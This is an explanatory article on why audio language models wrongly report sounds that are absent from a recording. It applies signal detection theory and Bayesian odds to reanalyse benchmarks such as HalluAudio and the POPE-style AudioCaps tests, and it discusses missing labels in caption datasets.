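# Why audio language models struggle to conclude that a sound is absent

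## What it takes to conclude that a sound is absent

An audio language model combines a language model with an audio encoder so that it can answer questions in text about a recording. When asked about a sound that never occurs in the recording, many models wrongly say yes or describe the missing sound. *HalluAudio* (2026), a benchmark for such errors, reports a systematic affirmative bias (a tendency to treat a sound as present beyond what the audio supports) when the acoustic evidence is weak or missing, though some of the tested models abstained.

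*AudioCaps* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2019), a collection of recordings with written captions, gives as its first example a street scene with a muffled rumble, a man and a woman talking in the background, and a siren in the distance. We could ask a model "Is there a sound of a siren in the audio?" and "Is there a sound of a dog?" The wording follows *Understanding Sounds, Missing the Questions* (2024), by its own account the first study of the problem. If we assume for now that no dog barks, the second is an absent-sound question, meaning a question about a sound that the recording does not contain. The two questions differ by a single noun, but answering yes to the first requires quite different evidence from answering no to the second.

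### From a recording to a yes or a no

The typical model consists of an audio encoder, an adapter and a language model, according to the survey *Towards General Auditory Intelligence* (2025). *Audio Flamingo Next* (2026) describes how these parts work in one open model. The software resamples the recording to 16,000 samples a second on one channel and computes a spectrogram, which records how much energy each of 128 frequency bands holds over time. The encoder takes the spectrogram in 30-second chunks and produces a series of vectors. The adapter, a two-layer network, maps these vectors into the space that the language model uses for words. Each resulting vector, called an audio token, covers 40 milliseconds, so ten seconds of audio become about 250 tokens.

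The language model then receives one sequence made up of its standing instructions, the audio tokens, and the tokens of the question. As *From Attention to Semantics* (Sun, Lv and colleagues, 2026) explains, the model predicts the answer one token at a time, and each prediction depends on everything earlier in the sequence. If the answer must be a single word, the decision depends on whether "yes" or "no" gets the higher probability.

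No separate component checks the clip for dogs, so the language model has to produce the answer "no" itself. The *StepAudio 2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model of the same general design, in which the encoder supplies a stable acoustic summary and the language model, which starts out as a text model, handles meaning, context and instructions. To answer, the language model relies on 250 vectors, none of which necessarily marks the absence of a dog, and on what it learned from text about streets and the animals in them.

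### One moment against the whole clip

A listener who hears a second of siren can conclude that the clip contains a siren and stop listening. Concluding that the clip contains no dog bark is justified only if the listener has searched the whole clip and would have noticed a bark had there been one.

*Inference About Absence as a Window Into the Mental Self-Model* (Mazor, 2025) illustrates the second requirement with a shopper who wants a durian, a fruit with a very strong smell. The shopper smells nothing and concludes that the shop has none, but then wonders whether their nose is working. They sniff a mandarin and can smell it. This tells them that they would have noticed a durian, though it adds no information about the shop's stock. The equivalent for an audio model would be to mix a faint bark into the street recording and ask the question again.

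A searcher can also be more confident that something is absent if they know precisely what the evidence for it would have been like. Mazor gives the example of an alphabet with a letter left out, where anyone who expects J between I and K sees the gap at once. A skipped beat in a regular series of beeps is obvious in the same way. It is much harder to be sure that no dog, of any size and at any distance, can be heard at any point in ten seconds of audio.

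Having to search the whole clip also creates more chances for error. Suppose a listener judges a clip second by second and says yes if any second seems to contain a bark. If the listener has an independent 2% chance of mistaking each dogless second for a bark, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, over ten seconds and 45% over thirty. Audio language models do not literally work like this, but the arithmetic shows why it is hard to answer no correctly when every moment has to be judged free of barks.

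The high-threshold model, an old account of human detection that Mazor discusses, shows the asymmetry in its most extreme form. When a signal is present, the observer detects it with probability p and says yes. An observer who detects nothing guesses, and says yes with probability g. The chance of a yes is therefore p + (1 − p)g when the signal is present and g when it is absent. Better hearing raises the first probability but not the second, which depends only on how willing the observer is to guess yes. Psychologists have mostly dropped this model, because perception comes in degrees even for very faint stimuli. Mazor argues that graded models are still asymmetric, since some trials with a signal give overwhelming evidence of presence, while trials without one almost never give overwhelming evidence of absence. People tend to be slower and less confident when they report that a stimulus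 is absent, even when they are right.

Recognising the sounds present in a clip also does little to stop audio language models from reporting absent ones. *A Sensitivity Analysis of Multi-Event Audio Grounding in Audio LLMs* (Lee, Jung and Lee, 2026) selected clips on which a model had correctly recognised at least three-quarters of the sounds present. The false-alarm rate on those clips was at most 0.3 percentage points lower than on all clips together.

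Ruling out a sound seems to require knowledge of your own hearing, although the philosopher Anna Farennikova holds that people perceive some absences directly. For example, you come back to your café table and see at once that your laptop is gone. Mazor replies that you wouldn't conclude this if a waiter were standing in front of the table, so the conclusion still depends on a belief about what you would be able to see. In the same way, a bus that drowns out the street for four seconds keeps you from concluding that no other sound occurred in that time.

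Feedback seems a more serious alternative to self-knowledge, at least for machines. An observer who learns of each mistake can raise or lower their threshold for reporting a sound until the errors balance, without any understanding of their own perception. Mazor grants that people do adjust this way over a run of trials, and a model could presumably do the same in training. But a threshold that is right on average will be wrong for the clip with the bus in it, where a "no" is less reliable than usual. Correcting for that requires some estimate of how audible a bark would have been in that recording.

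### What each answer does to the odds

Bayes' rule puts numbers on all this. Let H be the hit rate, the share of questions about present sounds that the model answers yes. Let F be the false-alarm rate, the share of absent-sound questions that it answers yes. Express the belief that the sound is there as odds, so that a 50% chance is odds of 1 to 1 and a 20% chance is 1 to 4. Then:

- odds after a yes = odds before × H / F
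- odds after a no = odds before × (1 − H) / (1 − F)

A model answers yes with probability H when the sound is present and F when it is absent, so the ratio H/F measures how strongly a yes indicates that the sound is present. The corresponding ratio for a no, as evidence that the sound is absent, is (1 − F)/(1 − H).

Suppose a person is undecided about whether a dog is barking and asks a good listener, with H = 0.9 and F = 0.1. A yes multiplies the odds by 9 and raises the probability of a dog to 90%. A no multiplies them by 0.1/0.9, or one ninth, and lowers the probability to 10%. A poor listener that catches only half of the sounds present has H = 0.5, with F still at 0.1. A yes from this listener multiplies the odds by 5 and raises the probability to 83%, only a little less than before. But a no multiplies the odds by 0.5/0.9, about 0.56, so the person should still think there is a 36%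 chance that a dog is barking.

The reason lies in the second formula. When false alarms are rare, 1 − F is close to 1, so a no multiplies the odds by roughly the miss rate, 1 − H. The strength of a no therefore depends mainly on how often the listener would have missed the sound, which is what the shopper asks about the durian. People seem to reason this way without the algebra. *When Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*, a paper in the journal *Cognitive Science*, reports two experiments in which participants judged whether a missing event was coincidence or a real pattern. Their judgments were much as a simple Bayesian model predicts, with less probable absences carrying more weight. If a model's H equals its F, neither a yes nor a no changes the odds. The starting odds also matter, especially for rare sounds.

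### Hearing well and leaning towards yes

A high false-alarm rate can come from poor hearing or from a readiness to say yes, and F alone does not distinguish them. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, does. It assumes that each recording gives the observer some amount of evidence for the sound and that the observer says yes whenever the evidence passes a threshold. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, use the standard formulas:

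- sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- criterion: c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.9) is 1.28 and z(0.1) is −1.28. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well a model can tell present sounds from absent ones. It is the distance between the evidence that present and absent sounds typically give, in units of their spread. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those two values. A model with a negative c answers yes on weak evidence, while one with a positive c requires strong evidence. The good listener above has d′ = 2.56 and c = 0. The poor one has half the sensitivity, d′ = 1.28, and c = +0.64.

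Accuracy mixes the two up. Here are three invented models, each tested on equal numbers of present and absent sounds:

| Model | H | F | Accuracy | d′ | c | A yes multiplies the odds by | A no multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.35 | 80% | 2.03 | −0.63 | 2.7 | 0.08 |
| B | 0.65 | 0.05 | 80% | 2.03 | +0.63 | 13 | 0.37 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.20 | 80% | 1.68 | 0 | 4 | 0.25 |

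A and B have the same accuracy and the same sensitivity, but opposite biases. A reports a third of the absent sounds as present, and B misses a third of the sounds that are present. C is less sensitive than either and matches their accuracy only because it is unbiased. Without its bias, A would score about 84% at the same sensitivity. A's "no" answers are also the most reliable of the three, because A says yes on weak evidence and says no only when it detects very little that resembles the sound.

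Two models can have similar accuracy but make opposite errors. Dong and colleagues tested whether text models could decide when a request needed a software tool. Gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini reached balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64. Gemma-2-9b rarely called the tool, even when it should have. Phi-3.5-mini called it on most examples, including many where it should not have, so a correction that helped one model would have hurt the other.

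The criterion c depends on the prompt as well as the model. In *Represented but misread* (2026), attempts to bias text models' answers mainly shifted the criterion and left sensitivity roughly unchanged. The formulas for d′ and c also assume that the evidence varies equally widely whether or not the signal is present. If that assumption fails, a change in criterion alone can alter the computed d′. The usual check is to plot z(H) against z(F) as the threshold moves, which should give a line of slope 1. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) reports slopes between 0.52 and 0.84 for language models. At a slope of 0.6, a listener whose false-alarm rate falls from 35% to 5% purely through greater caution gains about 0.5 in computed d′ without hearing any better. B would then be somewhat worse than A at telling present from absent, despite their identical figures in the table.

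Sensitivity, measured as d′, also depends on which absent sounds the testers choose, so d′ values from different tests cannot be compared. In *The Benefit Of Temporally-Strong Labels In Audio Event Classification*, Hershey, Ellis and colleagues (2021) relabelled part of AudioSet, a collection of about two million ten-second clips from video soundtracks. They tested sound classifiers using only absences that a person had confirmed, and most of these absent sounds were easy to confuse with sounds in the clip. Their d′ values, between 0.81 and 1.39, are much lower than those in earlier work, where most of the absent sounds had nothing to do with the clip.

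### Absent, inaudible or left out

We have assumed so far that the street recording has no dog in it, but in a real test somebody has to establish that. A caption that doesn't mention a dog could mean that no dog barked, that one barked three streets away, too faintly for anyone to pick out under the rumble, or that one barked audibly and the person who wrote the caption left it out. A plain "no" is the right answer only in the first case.

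Kim and colleagues remark that natural sounds are often brief, occluded or distant. A careful human listener may well say that such a faint sound is absent, and the most accurate answer may be that the recording does not settle the matter. A sound can also be lost before it reaches the model's encoder. Audio sampled 16,000 times a second contains nothing above 8 kilohertz, so the song of some bush-crickets can be plain in the original file but missing from the encoder's input. If the model then answers that no bush-cricket is singing, it is wrong about the recording, even though the answer is correct for the input it received.

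Omission is the larger problem because researchers so often treat captions and tags as the record of what a clip contains. Kim and colleagues told their caption writers to be literal, to leave out anything only visible, to ignore what speakers were saying, and to be detailed where applicable, but did not tell them to list every sound. The captions average nine words. Lee and colleagues, who build their test questions from a later version of the same collection, describe its captions as typically covering the salient events. Tags can also omit sounds. Kim and colleagues print the street scene's classification tags next to its caption, and the tags (rumble, vehicle, speech, car, outside) do not include a siren. *Text-to-Audio Grounding* (2021) notes that there is no direct link between a clip's AudioSet tags and its AudioCaps captions.

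AudioSet's tags have gaps because, as Hershey and colleagues explain, annotators judged only 2 to 15 of the 527 labels for each clip. When new annotators were told to mark every sound they perceived in part of the collection, the number of positive labels on those clips rose from 147,000 to 217,000. Some of the increase came from the new annotators choosing narrower labels, so that one "Speech" tag could become separate tags for a man and a woman, but a good part of it is probably newly found sound.

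The formula for a no also applies to a caption writer, who is in effect one more listener. Suppose that writers mention half of the sounds they can hear and never invent one. An omission then halves the odds that the sound is there. An electronic beep in a forest recording might start at 1%, and the omission lowers that to 0.5%. It is safe to count the beep as absent, but mainly because it was unlikely to begin with. (Hershey and colleagues make the same point about AudioSet, where any one sound is rare, so an unlabelled sound is usually absent.) The evidence from a caption is weakest for sounds that fit the scene. Seagulls in a recording of waves might start at 30%, and the omission lowers that to almost 18%, so gulls would be audible in more than one in six of the clips where they were counted as absent.

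More captions per clip help, up to a point. AudioCaps has one caption for each training clip and five for each test clip. If each writer omitted an audible sound half the time, five independent writers would all omit it only one time in 32. But the writers aren't independent, because Kim and colleagues showed them the AudioSet tags as hints, and everybody is apt to skip a quiet background sound. Sun and colleagues compare the events in a model's descriptions with reference captions to decide which are real and which are hallucinated, so some of the "hallucinations" may be sounds that the model detected and the writers omitted.

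Such errors are concentrated among the clips that a classifier scores highly. In *Addressing Missing Labels in Large-Scale Sound Event Recognition Using a Teacher-Student Framework*, Fonseca, Hershey and colleagues (2020) trained a classifier on AudioSet and looked for clips with high scores for a sound that no annotator had checked. In a small, informal listening check on a few types of sound, most of these clips did contain the sound. Dropping only the highest-scoring 1% or so of the unchecked negatives from training produced most of the improvement they could get. A model that answers yes where an unchecked label is negative may therefore be correct. However, when Hershey and colleagues sent the highest-scoring clips for each sound to human annotators, many turned out not to contain it. High-scoring clips thus include both unlabeled instances of the sound and other sounds that resemble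 it, and the way to tell them apart is to have a person listen for that particular sound.

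## A benchmark that compares present and absent sounds

*HalluAudio* attempts this kind of checking on a larger scale. It has 5,720 questions about speech, environmental sound and music, which three PhD-level annotators checked against the recordings. A year earlier, *AHa-Bench* (Cheng et al., 2025) offered about a thousand manually checked questions and tested seven open models.

The newer benchmark's paper also claims that affirmative bias is "most pronounced in environmental sound tasks", because a model doing these tasks has to infer a "no" from events that don't occur. The benchmark's own tables support this claim for some models and contradict it for others, although the reasoning is plausible.

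### Building and scoring the questions

The speech clips come from Common Voice, a multilingual speech collection, and the environmental sounds from FSD50K, an open collection of human-labelled sound events. The music comes from GTZAN, which sorts clips by genre, and from two sets of recordings of the mridangam, a South Indian drum. The researchers wrote question templates and filled them in with each clip's annotations, or with deliberately mismatched labels to ask about things the clip lacks.

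Two of the seven environmental-sound tasks matter most here. Sound Presence has 260 questions of the form "Does the recording contain a '[LABEL]' sound?" Mismatched Query has 257 questions in nearly the same words, but the label is a random absent sound. These labels are chosen without regard to the scene, so they should be among the easiest to reject. The other five tasks ask whether two sounds overlap, which comes first, whether both occur, whether there are several types of sound, and which is louder.

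It is a little unclear how thoroughly humans checked the questions. According to the main text, every question went through three rounds with two annotators and a senior reviewer, but the appendix describes manual inspection of "stratified subsets". Agreement between annotators was high (Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.91), and they revised or discarded 4–5% of the candidate questions. Some of the paper's counts are also inconsistent. The task counts add up to 5,917 rather than 5,720, and the text gives the number of models as 12 but lists 14. These errors don't matter much for the results, but they are a reason to check the paper's other statements against its tables.

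The researchers report accuracy, plus some measures meant to catch biases that accuracy hides:

- yes share = yes answers / all yes-or-no questions
- false refusal rate = refusals / all questions in the domain

The correct answer is yes for about half of the presence and mismatched questions combined. Rates calculated from the accuracy table show that Kimi-Audio answered yes to about 94% of all these questions and Audio Flamingo 3 to about 22%.

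The paper also uses a measure called conditional accuracy to argue that models with a strong bias toward answering yes do well on positive cases and badly on negative ones. But it describes the measure inconsistently. The formula divides correct answers by all yes-or-no questions, which is plain accuracy, while the text mentions splitting questions by the model's answer and the discussion concerns a split by the correct answer. The accuracy table already separates present from absent sounds, so we can calculate hit rates and false-alarm rates without this measure.

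### Hit rates and false alarms

A model's accuracy on Sound Presence is its hit rate H, and 100% minus its accuracy on Mismatched Query is its false-alarm rate F. GPT-4o-Audio scored 95.35% and 39.84%, so H is about 95% and F about 60%. Then z(H) = 1.68 and z(F) = 0.26, which gives d′ = 1.68 − 0.26 = 1.42 and c = −(1.68 + 0.26)/2 = −0.97. The same calculation for seven of the models gives:

| Model | Yes to present sounds (H) | Yes to absent sounds (F) | Sensitivity d′ | Criterion c |
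|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 94% | 94% | 0.0 | −1.5 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 98% | 89% | 0.8 | −1.6 |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 95% | 60% | 1.4 | −1.0 |
| Step-Audio-2 | 99% | 37% | 2.7 | −1.1 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 27% | 16% | 0.4 | +0.8 |
| MiMo-Audio | 72% | 5% | 2.2 | +0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 88% | 2% | 3.3 | +0.5 |

With about 260 questions of each kind, chance alone could move these d′ values by roughly 0.25 to 0.5 either way. The top and bottom of the table differ by far more than that.

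The conversion assumes that every presence question has the answer yes. The paper never states this, so it is worth checking in the released data before relying on the figures, but the scores suggest that exceptions are rare. Qwen2-Audio rejected only 11% of the random labels. If a tenth of the presence questions had the answer no, it would presumably have got most of those wrong too, and scored about 91% at most. It scored 97.60%, so by the same reasoning at most about 3% of the presence questions have the answer no.

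We also have to assume that errors on absent sounds are yes answers. The benchmark sorts replies into yes, no and refusal by matching keywords, and a refusal always counts as an error, so the false-alarm rates in the table are upper limits. If a quarter of GPT-4o-Audio's errors on absent sounds were refusals, its F would fall to 45%, its d′ would rise to 1.8 and its c would move to −0.8, which is still a clear lean towards yes.

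Four of the seven models lean towards yes and three towards no. Kimi-Audio says yes to 93.61% of present sounds, but it says yes to absent sounds just as often, so its answers on this test don't indicate whether a sound is in the recording. Qwen2-Audio is only slightly better. Audio Flamingo 3 has the same 55% average over the two tasks as Qwen2-Audio, but it leans towards no and misses nearly three-quarters of the sounds that are present. As with the two tool-calling models, making these two more reluctant to say yes would help only one, Qwen2-Audio.

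Step-Audio-2 and GPT-4o-Audio lean towards yes about equally, but Step-Audio-2 is much better at telling present sounds from absent ones. With the same sensitivity and a neutral threshold, it would average about 92% on the two tasks instead of 81%. GPT-4o-Audio would rise only from 68% to 76%, so a good part of its error comes from poor sensitivity. Kimi-Audio would stay at 50% at any threshold. These projections come from the signal detection formulas, which assume equal spread, and nobody has tested them on these models.

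A "no" from GPT-4o-Audio is still informative despite the model's false alarms, because it rarely answers no when the sound is present. By the odds formula, its no multiplies the odds that the sound is present by 0.12, almost exactly as a no from Qwen2.5-Omni does. A yes multiplies the odds by 1.6 if it comes from GPT-4o-Audio and by 48 if it comes from Qwen2.5-Omni. The figure of 48 is based on about five false alarms in 257 questions, so it could easily be half or double.

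Qwen2.5-Omni is a problem for the paper's own account of the bias. The discussion names it, with Qwen2-Audio and Kimi-Audio, as a model that answers yes too often across speech and environmental sound. The researchers did not test it on speech, and on absent environmental sounds it had the lowest false-alarm rate of all. Perhaps it overuses yes on the other sound tasks. The paper doesn't give the split of right answers for those tasks, so their accuracies cannot be converted into hit and false-alarm rates. (The table also prints 87.97% for this model on both presence and overlap, which may be coincidence or a copying slip. Its low false-alarm rate doesn't depend on that figure.)

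### Models that refuse to answer

The table leaves out two models, Pengi and Gemini-2.5-Flash. Gemini-2.5-Flash scored 10.12% on present sounds and 78.24% on absent ones, which would give it a negative d′. That would mean it reported sounds more often when they were absent than when they were present, which is implausible as a measure of hearing. The researchers report that the model refused broadly, in one case claiming that it had no access to external audio files. Many of its errors on present sounds may have been refusals. Its high score on absent sounds is harder to explain by refusals, though the keyword matching may have counted some of them as "no".

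A false refusal occurs when a model declines to answer a question that the recording settles. In speech, these refusals clustered on harder tasks, such as counting words or comparing speeds. Qwen2-Audio scored 3.35% on comparing the speed of two words and 0% on comparing their loudness. In music, it scored 0% on both order and loudness, which the appendix also attributes to refusals. MiMo-Audio and Step-Audio-2 rarely refused on either speech or environmental sound, so Step-Audio-2's 37% false alarms are probably almost all actual "yes" answers rather than refusals.

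"Models say yes too readily about environmental sounds" is a poor summary of these results, because some models decline to answer and others deny sounds that are plainly there. According to the appendix's discussion of failure cases, models often wrongly affirm when the audio is speech, while environmental sound tends to draw "false refusals or overly cautious responses", and false refusals are frequent when a question requires recognising that something is absent. Wrong affirmations and false refusals can both occur in one benchmark because different models fail in different ways.

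The description of refusals isn't entirely reliable either. Qwen2-Audio's refusals supposedly "spike" on the loudness comparison for environmental sound, but the model scored 95.78% on that task, so it can't have refused more than about 4% of the questions.

Scoring refusals as errors also affects what the benchmark counts as hallucination. *MISHAP-Bench* (Soi, Segalini and colleagues, 2026) sampled 1,000 responses to *HalluAudio* questions from eight open models and had people judge whether the audio supported each claim. The judges found substantially fewer hallucinations than *HalluAudio*'s scorer did, and the same happened with *AHa-Bench*. One reason is that a scorer that looks only for the right answer penalises a model for admitting uncertainty. This is a fair objection to treating overall error rates as hallucination rates, but it applies less to models such as Kimi-Audio, which rarely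 refused and gave the same answer whether or not the sound was there.

### Is environmental sound the hardest place to say no?

The proposed reason for the claim is plausible. Suppose a model must decide whether the word "and" comes before the word "used" in a recording. If "used" comes first, the recording contains evidence that the answer is no. Likewise, a clip of solo piano is evidence that the instrument isn't a violin, because a solo recording has only one instrument. But nothing in a forest recording excludes an electronic beep, since a beep can occur alongside birdsong or wind. The model can rule out a beep only by searching the whole clip.

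But this is a difference between questions more than between kinds of audio. Checking whether a word occurs anywhere in a speech requires the same exhaustive search, whereas a model can answer whether thunder came before rain once it hears the rain first. *HalluAudio* asks mostly one mix of questions about speech and another about environmental sound, so any difference in results between the two could come from the audio, the questions or the models' training. The paper proposes missing evidence as the reason but does not isolate it. That would require the same type of question in every domain, with absent items that are equally easy to tell from what is in the clip.

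The speech results allow a rough check. Two tasks ask whether a recording matches a transcript that the researchers had altered by swapping or deleting words, so the right answer should be no. (Step-Audio-2 scored only 2.53% on the deletions while refusing very little, which would be almost impossible if many of the questions had the answer yes.) Seven models took these tasks as well as the one with random absent sounds. The table gives the share of questions that each answered correctly:

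| Model | Absent environmental sound | Transcript with words swapped | Transcript with words deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 6% | 15% | 13% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 11% | 59% | 51% |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 40% | 75% | 70% |
| Pengi | 46% | 12% | 12% |
| Step-Audio-2 | 63% | 14% | 3% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 78% | 57% | 12% |
| MiMo-Audio | 95% | 91% | 73% |
| Average | 49% | 46% | 33% |

Kimi-Audio, Qwen2-Audio and GPT-4o-Audio fit the claim, since they did worse on absent sounds than on either kind of altered transcript. The other four did worse on the transcripts. Step-Audio-2 accepted nearly all the transcripts with deletions even though the missing words were audible in the recording, so a model evidently can fail to use contrary evidence in the audio.

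Altered transcripts may be harder to reject than random sound labels, so the results don't establish that the bias is stronger in speech. An altered transcript matches the recording almost everywhere, and a model that checks only the gist will accept it, while a random sound label usually resembles nothing in the clip. Still, the models were on average no better at rejecting altered transcripts than absent sounds, so the tables don't show that environmental sound is the worst case.

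Yes-rates on ordering and counting raise further doubts. The paper reports the strongest skew towards yes on these tasks and calls the bias "largely domain-agnostic", although the same discussion ends by singling out environmental sound. Counting could be made to fit the explanation, because a listener who hears a word twice must rule out a third occurrence before denying that the speaker said it three times. Ordering is harder to fit, because a model that can identify both words can answer no once it hears them in the opposite order.

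The music results can't settle the question. MiMo-Audio had the highest average, 76%, and no other model averaged more than 59%. On telling speech from music, three models scored 100% and two scored 0%. Scores on genre questions ranged from 46% to 80%. On the ordering task, seven of the ten models scored exactly 0, 50 or 100%, which looks more like a default answer than a response to the audio. The researchers averaged three runs of 297 questions, or 891 answers, and half of 891 isn't a whole number, so the scores of exactly 50% can't be plain accuracies on the stated set. According to the appendix, Qwen2.5-Omni and GPT-4o-Audio both answered yes almost every time on ordering, so their scores should be nearly the same, but they were 49.38% and 99.66%.

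Other work on music suggests that ranking whole domains may be too coarse. *Music Hallucination in Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports yes-biases from 20.2% to 99.0% across models, and large differences between musical attributes within a model. Qwen2-Audio's yes-bias was 80.3% for instruments, compared with 67.1% overall, and Audio Flamingo 3's was 38.6% for tempo, compared with 23.5% overall. GPT-4o Audio had a yes-bias of 1.9% on questions about musical key, with accuracy near chance. A model of the same family accepted 60% of random absent sounds in *HalluAudio*, so yes-bias seems to depend heavily on the subject of the question.

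Soi and colleagues tested ten models on open-ended questions, many with false premises. All ten hallucinated most on music, less on environmental sound and least on speech. Much like the explanation above, theirs suggests that speech supplies explicit words to check a question against, while music and other sounds need interpretation. On questions about the recording itself, the difference between music and environmental sound was sometimes tiny. Kimi-Audio's hallucination rate was 70.5% for music, 71.8% for environmental sound and 30.9% for speech. These figures cover many kinds of unsupported claims, so they don't measure a tendency to answer yes. They do suggest that the difference between speech and the other two domains is more robust than any difference specific to environmental sound.

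### The same models on another test

The leans in the seven-model table reappear only weakly on other recordings, which suggests that they are not fixed traits of the models. *SpotSound* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces a model that finds when a sound occurs in a long recording, and first tests whether existing models can tell that the sound occurs at all. The researchers asked about a sound in each clip, then about a sound from another clip. The second sound shared no words with the original query and did not appear in the first clip's annotations. One test set, Clotho-Moment, has 6,649 queries about one-minute recordings, and another, AudioGrounding, has 100 about ten-second clips.

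Kimi-Audio accepted 35% of the absent sounds in Clotho-Moment and 39% in AudioGrounding, far below its 94% in *HalluAudio*. Its hit rate also fell, to 55% on both sets, which left its criterion close to neutral and its sensitivity still poor (d′ around 0.5 and 0.4). Qwen2-Audio was still moderately biased towards yes on Clotho-Moment (c = −0.4) but had almost no bias on AudioGrounding. Audio Flamingo 3 changed the most. It recognised 66% of the present sounds in Clotho-Moment and 89% in AudioGrounding, up from 27%, and was slightly biased towards yes on AudioGrounding.

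The two studies differ in too many ways to say what caused the change. Sun, Zhou and colleagues used descriptive captions where the other benchmark used bare labels, and their recordings and instructions to the models also differed. They relied on annotations to determine which sounds were absent, so a few of the apparent false alarms may have been correct. Paraphrasing the questions in *HalluAudio* changed accuracy very little, which makes superficial wording a less likely cause, though accuracy can stay the same while the balance of yes and no answers shifts. Kimi-Audio showed weak sensitivity in both studies but an extreme bias toward yes in only one, so a criterion measured on one benchmark is a poor guide to how often the model will say an absent sound is present on another.

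## Which absent sounds, scenes and wordings draw a false yes

False alarms depend on the question and the recording as well as the model. Some absent sounds are harder to reject than others, any absent sound is harder to rule out in a busy recording, and a small change of wording can double the false-alarm rate.

### Random, frequent and plausible sounds

Kuan, Huang and Lee already varied the choice of absent sound in 2024, in *Understanding Sounds, Missing the Questions*. They took the labels of each AudioCaps clip as the list of sounds present. They then chose absent sounds from the remaining labels in three ways, adapted from POPE, a test of whether image models report objects that a picture doesn't show:

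- random: any label that the clip lacks
- popular: the most frequent labels in the whole dataset, leaving out those the clip has
- adversarial: the labels that most often occur together with the clip's own, again leaving out those it has

The adversarial method produces plausible absent sounds, such as seagulls for a clip of waves. Each method supplied 15,110 questions about absent sounds, alongside 15,110 about present ones. Researchers still use this benchmark, as in *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026).

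The 2024 paper reports precision and recall for the answer "no", so the false-alarm rate is 100% minus the recall, and the hit rate follows from recall and accuracy. These are the rates when the models always output the most probable next token, averaged over five wordings of the question:

| System | Yes to present sounds | Yes to random absent sounds | Yes to popular absent sounds | Yes to plausible absent sounds |
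|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Audio-Chat | 99% | 70% | 83% | 88% |
| SALMONN-13B | 99% | 63% | 68% | 79% |
| SALMONN-7B | 99% | 87% | 68% | 79% |
| LTU-AS | 60% | 56% | 65% | 59% |
| Captions read by ChatGPT | 62% | 2% | 29% | 20% |

As expected, Qwen-Audio-Chat and SALMONN-13B said yes to most of the random absent sounds, more of the popular ones and still more of the plausible ones. LTU-AS said yes about equally often whether or not the sound was there. The SALMONN-7B row looks wrong, because its last two figures match those of SALMONN-13B almost exactly. Hsu, Chiang and colleagues (2025) retested SALMONN-7B in *Reducing Object Hallucination in Large Audio-Language Models via Audio-Aware Decoding*, and their scores imply 86% and 89% instead.

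Two later reruns make the effect of plausibility less certain. In the three models that Hsu and colleagues tested, plausible absent sounds drew only 2 to 6 percentage points more false alarms than random ones, and popular sounds drew 1 to 3 points fewer. *TAD* (Chang, Si and colleagues, 2026) reports false-alarm rates for Qwen2-Audio of 73% on random sounds, 71% on popular ones and 78% on plausible ones. The gap was much larger for the other model tested, Gemma-3n, which had false-alarm rates of 65% on plausible sounds and 45% on random ones.

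The questions in these reruns also look inconsistent. Qwen2-Audio's accuracy on the plausible set was 47%, lower than if it had answered yes every time. Most of the drop from the random set came from questions about present sounds. The model's hit rate was 92% on the random set but about 70% on the other two, even though all three are supposed to share the same questions about present sounds. In the 2024 table, hit rates stay constant across the sets. The sizes don't match either. Chang and colleagues count 30,220 questions in the random set, as the original description implies, but 31,047 in the plausible set and 31,376 in the popular one. Perhaps the files in circulation differ from the ones that Kuan, Huang and Lee describe, or some labels are wrong. Until somebody checks, a drop in accuracy from the random set to the plausible one is weak evidence that plausible sounds fool models.

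### Good captions and wrong answers

Kuan, Huang and Lee also asked the models to describe the clips, and had GPT-4 compare the descriptions with the reference captions and labels. About 22% of the objects SALMONN-13B mentioned were unsupported, and its descriptions covered 19% of the reference objects. A specialised captioning model did about the same, at 25% and 18%. Qwen-Audio-Chat and SALMONN-7B were similar, while LTU-AS was far worse.

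In the last row of the table, ChatGPT answered the yes/no questions from that specialised model's captions and a speech transcript, without access to the audio. It said yes to only 2% of random absent sounds. Since the audio language models described clips about as well as the specialised model but did much worse on the questions, *Understanding Sounds, Missing the Questions* concludes that they can process the audio but probably don't fully understand such questions.

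The conclusion goes further than the scores support. When ChatGPT answered from captions, it gave few false alarms but missed 38% of the sounds present, because it usually says no to a sound that the caption omits. The paper's main score, F1 computed for the answer "no", favours a system that leans towards no. Sensitivity (d′) gives a different ranking. On random absent sounds, d′ is about 2.3 for the caption system, 2.0 for Qwen-Audio-Chat and 1.9 for SALMONN-13B. On plausible ones, the caption system falls to 1.1, level with Qwen-Audio-Chat and below SALMONN-13B at roughly 1.5. These figures are rough because they come from averages over five wordings, and when hit rates are close to 100%, a difference of one percentage point can change d′ by 0.3 or more. But they suggest that the audio models could tell present sounds from absent ones about as well as the caption system, and said yes far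 more readily.

Describing a clip also never requires a model to rule out a sound. Given a clip of a dog, it can output "a dog barks" and stop, regardless of how it would answer a question about a cat. A model can therefore caption well and still have a strong bias toward answering yes, so a good caption isn't evidence that it misunderstood the question.

### Common sounds and their usual companions

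Leng, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *The Curse of Multi-Modalities*, propose that frequent or plausible sounds are harder to reject because models learn misleading associations from their training captions. If captions mention barking very often, or nearly always mention it when there is a dog, a model may report barking in a clip where the dog only whimpers.

They took their counts from Auto-ACD, a large collection of captioned audio, where the most frequent events include birds chirping, cars passing, dogs barking and people speaking. Their audio test has 200 clips. Each comes with one question about an event that occurs and one about an event that doesn't. Half of the clips probe events that are common overall, and the other half probe events that often go with the same subject, such as barking for a dog. To measure how closely two events go together, they used a co-occurrence score:

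- score = captions mentioning both / (captions mentioning the first + captions mentioning the second)

A pair scores 0.5 if the two always appear together and 0 if they never do. In a separate analysis of three models, false yes answers were associated with higher scores than correct rejections.

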